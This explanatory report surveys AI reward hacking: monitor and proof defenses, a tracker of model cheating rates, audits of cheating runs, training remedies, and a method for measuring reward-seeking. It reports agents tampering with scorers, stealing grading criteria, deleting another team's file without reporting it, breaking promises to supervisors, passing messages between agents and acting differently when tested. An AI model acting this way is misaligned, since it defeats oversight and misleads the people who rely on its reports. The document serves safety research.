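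Proofs can completely rule out some exploits of a reward. A developer could in principle prove that a submitted program cannot change the tests or the recorded score, which would have prevented the tampering in several of the earlier experiments. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the reward, but the checker then becomes the target of exploits, as it did with Google DeepMind's agents. No proof would have stopped GPT-4o from learning to flatter people, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice.

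For a monitor, rationing attempts is the most promising of the three. The strictest limit is zero, which a developer can set during training by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. In deployment, a monitor can work like a lockout, but it has to count attempts across all copies of a model. Suppose it catches 99 percent of attempts to break a rule, and 1,200 agents each make one. If the system stops only the agents it catches, at least one of the others is almost certain to get through. If the agents try one after another and the first alarm stops them all, the chance that any gets through is 1 percent.

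The drawback is false alarms. If the same agents take 100 honest actions each and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, there will be about 12 false alarms, each of which halts all the agents until a person has reviewed it. Lower error rates would help, but a monitor can't provide protection comparable to that of the 128-bit key, because a policy can describe or carry out the same forbidden act in countless ways, some of which will look innocent. A proof could show that every action reaches the monitor, but not that the monitor judges it correctly.

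The developer of an isolated environment can use all of these defenses by capping the number of outside requests, protecting each internal service with a long random key, and putting the environment behind verified software. Isolation rules are also easier to state formally than the goals of a reward, because "no data leaves this machine" means much the same to everyone.

Developers still have to prove the right theorem. Before they reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a shared service for installing software. A proof that the service had no memory errors would not have ruled this out, because a program can work correctly and still pass messages between its users. The developer would have had to design the service so that nothing one agent did could change what another agent saw, and then prove that this was true. Even then, the proof would not have covered the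 credentials that the agents later found exposed on the internet.

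## Whether cheating has fallen: Gray Swan's tests and the reward-seeking study

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It compares 20 models on the same tasks, and the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheated. If models' ability to keep trying with little effort made defense hopeless, they would cheat more with each generation, because more training gives them more chances to find exploits and more reward for using them.

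### Rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan writes its own test scenarios and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

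A model's rate is the share of its runs that include a cheat, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
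| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The order of the leading models is uncertain. The statistical error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A developer could probably fix the first model more easily than the second.

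Neither problem affects the main result, which is that the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The leading developers all use reinforcement learning, so their models all lose nothing by making an attempt. If that were enough to make a model cheat, all the rates should be high. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models had rates below 20 percent. Flash is Google's cheaper line, though, so comparing it with the Gemini 4 models is not like for like.

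The spread suggests that developers' choices matter, but not which ones. A model may cheat less because it can solve more of the tasks honestly, because its safety training happened to resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

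### How much depends on the test

Other tests had less favorable results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. In these tests, another AI model simulated the outside world, and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off. GPT-6 Astra was released before GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads Gray Swan's ranking. OpenAI may have corrected the behavior in the later version, or Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may not provoke it.

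The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, going to elaborate lengths to steal the grading criteria.

How much cheating is found also depends on how carefully someone reads the records. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks, but only 26.1 percent honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark on which NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs.

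Kouremetis also tested how much instructions reduce cheating. A list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, so a test that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement. AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and describes its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

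A fixed set of tests measures rare behavior poorly. A model that cheats in 0.3 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without cheating. Developers cannot train on Gray Swan's scenarios because they are secret, but a developer that always released the version with the best score would still be selecting for versions that do well on those 25 scenarios.

A low rate of cheating can also become a high one when agents work together. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent applied to 1,200 independent agents, about the number on the Hugging Face message board, around ten would cheat, and others might copy them, as in Vaid's experiments. The Decoder, a news site, reports AISI's warning that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, because their cheating could be harder to detect and more damaging when it succeeds.

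### Keeping exploits out of the finished model

The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks that reward cheating. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

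Repairs help even if the developer misses some flaws. Suppose a training run makes five million attempts, one in twenty of them at tasks with a particular flaw, and the policy exploits the flaw once in every 10,000 attempts at those tasks. The exploit will succeed about 25 times. In the puzzle-game experiments described earlier, that many successes gave a run between a one-in-ten and an even chance of learning the behavior. If the developer repairs nine-tenths of the flawed tasks, the exploit succeeds only two or three times, and the policy probably never learns it.

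Preventing a model from learning one exploit may also prevent it from learning others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits behave like general skills. A model that had learned one could apply it to new tasks and find further exploits more quickly. When researchers trained a second model to imitate one that had learned to cheat, the second model cheated more too. But Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, so fixes may not keep pace.

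Developers can also screen out attempts that a monitor flags. This avoids rewarding evasion, but Wong and colleagues found that training can still reinforce the hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that makes use of the flagged attempts. It appeared on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026, and most of the researchers belonged to MATS, a training program for AI safety research.

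GRAFT adds an adapter, a separate set of parameters, to the model. When a monitor detects a hack, training can change only the adapter. The researchers remove the adapter after training, along with what it learned. Because flagged attempts aren't penalized, training gives the model no incentive to hide its hacks from the monitor.

In the experiments, removing the adapter could prevent kinds of hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. A plausible reason is that detected and undetected hacks come from the same general tendency. If the adapter learns that tendency from detected hacks, the rest of the model has less to learn from undetected ones. If so, the method would protect less against hacks that have little in common with those the monitor caught. Hu and colleagues tested only small models with simple monitors, so it is too early to say whether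 GRAFT would work on models as large as those in Gray Swan's ranking.

An older Anthropic method tries to keep hacking from leading to worse misconduct, accepting that some hacks will get through. During training, the developer tells the model that hacking is allowed. In Anthropic's experiments, this reduced wider misconduct such as deception and sabotage by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still hacked more than 99 percent of the time. The Decoder reports that models warned against hacking showed the most misconduct, and that Anthropic already uses the method in training Claude as a backstop against hacks it fails to detect.

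This seems to conflict with Kouremetis's finding that warnings reduce cheating, but his models were no longer being trained. A warning to a finished model conveys what the user wants. During training, if a model ignores the warning, cheats and gets the reward, it learns that breaking rules works. Giving it permission to cheat keeps it from learning this, though it still learns the exploit.

### Cheap attempts for the defender

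Language models also make it easier to look for remedies. A research agent can propose a training method, try it on a small model, measure the result and start again, and like an attacking agent, it doesn't tire. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 agents outperformed human researchers on an alignment task by a wide margin, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap they were meant to close, and also found ways to hack the reward.

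Anthropic followed this in August with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Its agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. They reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic has released the software that ran the agents so that other developers can use it on their own models.

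The main limit is that the failure must be "well-characterized", the term used in the title. An agent can improve a score only if somebody has already worked out how to measure the failure, so the approach does little against an exploit that nobody has noticed. Choosing the method with the best score also means optimizing against a proxy again, and Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that produces reward hacking.

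The agents tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). If that is a rate per run, a batch of 100 independent runs has a 91 percent chance of including at least one attempt to cheat. A developer who picks the best result from a large batch would have to check that result with particular care, because a successful cheat is likely to score unusually high.

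### Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader

All the rates so far measure only what models do, so we can't tell from them why a model behaved well. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a method for investigating this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The paper defines reward-seeking as acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. The grader may be the scoring program in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor in deployment.

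Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering who scores its work. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader wants good behavior. In one example of reward-seeking, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

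To measure the tendency, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader. Telling the model in the prompt is unreliable because models can doubt such claims. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented papers, news articles and textbook passages written as if a particular claim were true.

Instilling only one belief would not show whether the model is trying to please the grader. Suppose the documents describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python code, over ordinary loops. The model might then write more comprehensions to please the grader, because it has concluded that users like them, or just because the documents brought them to mind.

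The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other authority prefers loops) − (rate when the preferences are reversed)

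If a model writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time regardless of what anyone prefers, its gap is 70 − 70, or zero, so its habit cancels out. The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early stages to late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed fairly close to zero. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

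The same happened in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
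|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

To check the measure, the researchers used models whose inclinations they already knew. They trained one version of GPT-OSS to flatter the user, another to flatter the grader and a third to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favored the authority each version was trained to flatter. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. For the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points in the unmodified model to 86 in the one trained to hack. It rose far less for Kimi K2.5, consistent with Redwood's view that Kimi had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

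The 86 points come from a choice between two harmless ways of writing code, so they measure how closely the model follows the grader, not how much damage it would do. The 33 points show that the model already tended to follow the grader before Redwood trained it to hack.

### Better aims or better guesses

The promise test shows how a model can appear to improve while becoming less trustworthy. When the two versions of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise in 9 percent of cases and the earlier one in 24 percent. An evaluator who tested them only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more honest. But when the two versions believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late one broke its promise more than twice as often as the earlier one. If this second belief applied in more than about a quarter of real situations,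 the late version would break more promises overall.

Gray Swan's low rates could come from models that want to do the user's task properly, or from models that have learned that testers look for cheating and mark it down. Ordinary safety training can produce both kinds. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change what a model believes graders reward without changing its preferences. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, models that had learned to cheat behaved safely in chat after such training, but remained more misaligned than usual when they worked as agents.

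The o3 results make the fall from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5 weaker evidence of better aims than it appears. They do not establish that the leading models on Gray Swan's list are guessing, because those models have been through safety training and the o3 versions had not.

Repeating the tests on copies of a model trained to hold opposite beliefs about graders would help show whether its good behavior depends on what it thinks the grader wants. A tester could train one copy on documents in which graders reward finishing at any cost while users want the rules kept, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies would then go through scenarios like Gray Swan's. If the original model cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and both copies stayed near that figure, its good behavior would not depend on its guess about the grader. If the first copy cheated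 in half its runs, the model's good behavior would depend on that guess. Outside testers usually lack permission to retrain closed models, so developers would have to run this test themselves or allow others to.

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking at successive stages of training. Developers have begun to look for signs of it. Anthropic found internal activity associated with awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of the training attempts it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. That finding alone does not show reward-seeking, because a model can have this internal activity and still do what the user asked.

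Records of real use would offer another check, since a model that behaves well only under test should cheat more when nothing suggests a test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's collection of cases, is only partly such a record, because 18 of its incidents come from METR's own capability evaluations. In 25 of its cases, an agent both overreached and deceived. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. However, the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and a model that is good at predicting when people are watching would produce fewer of those.
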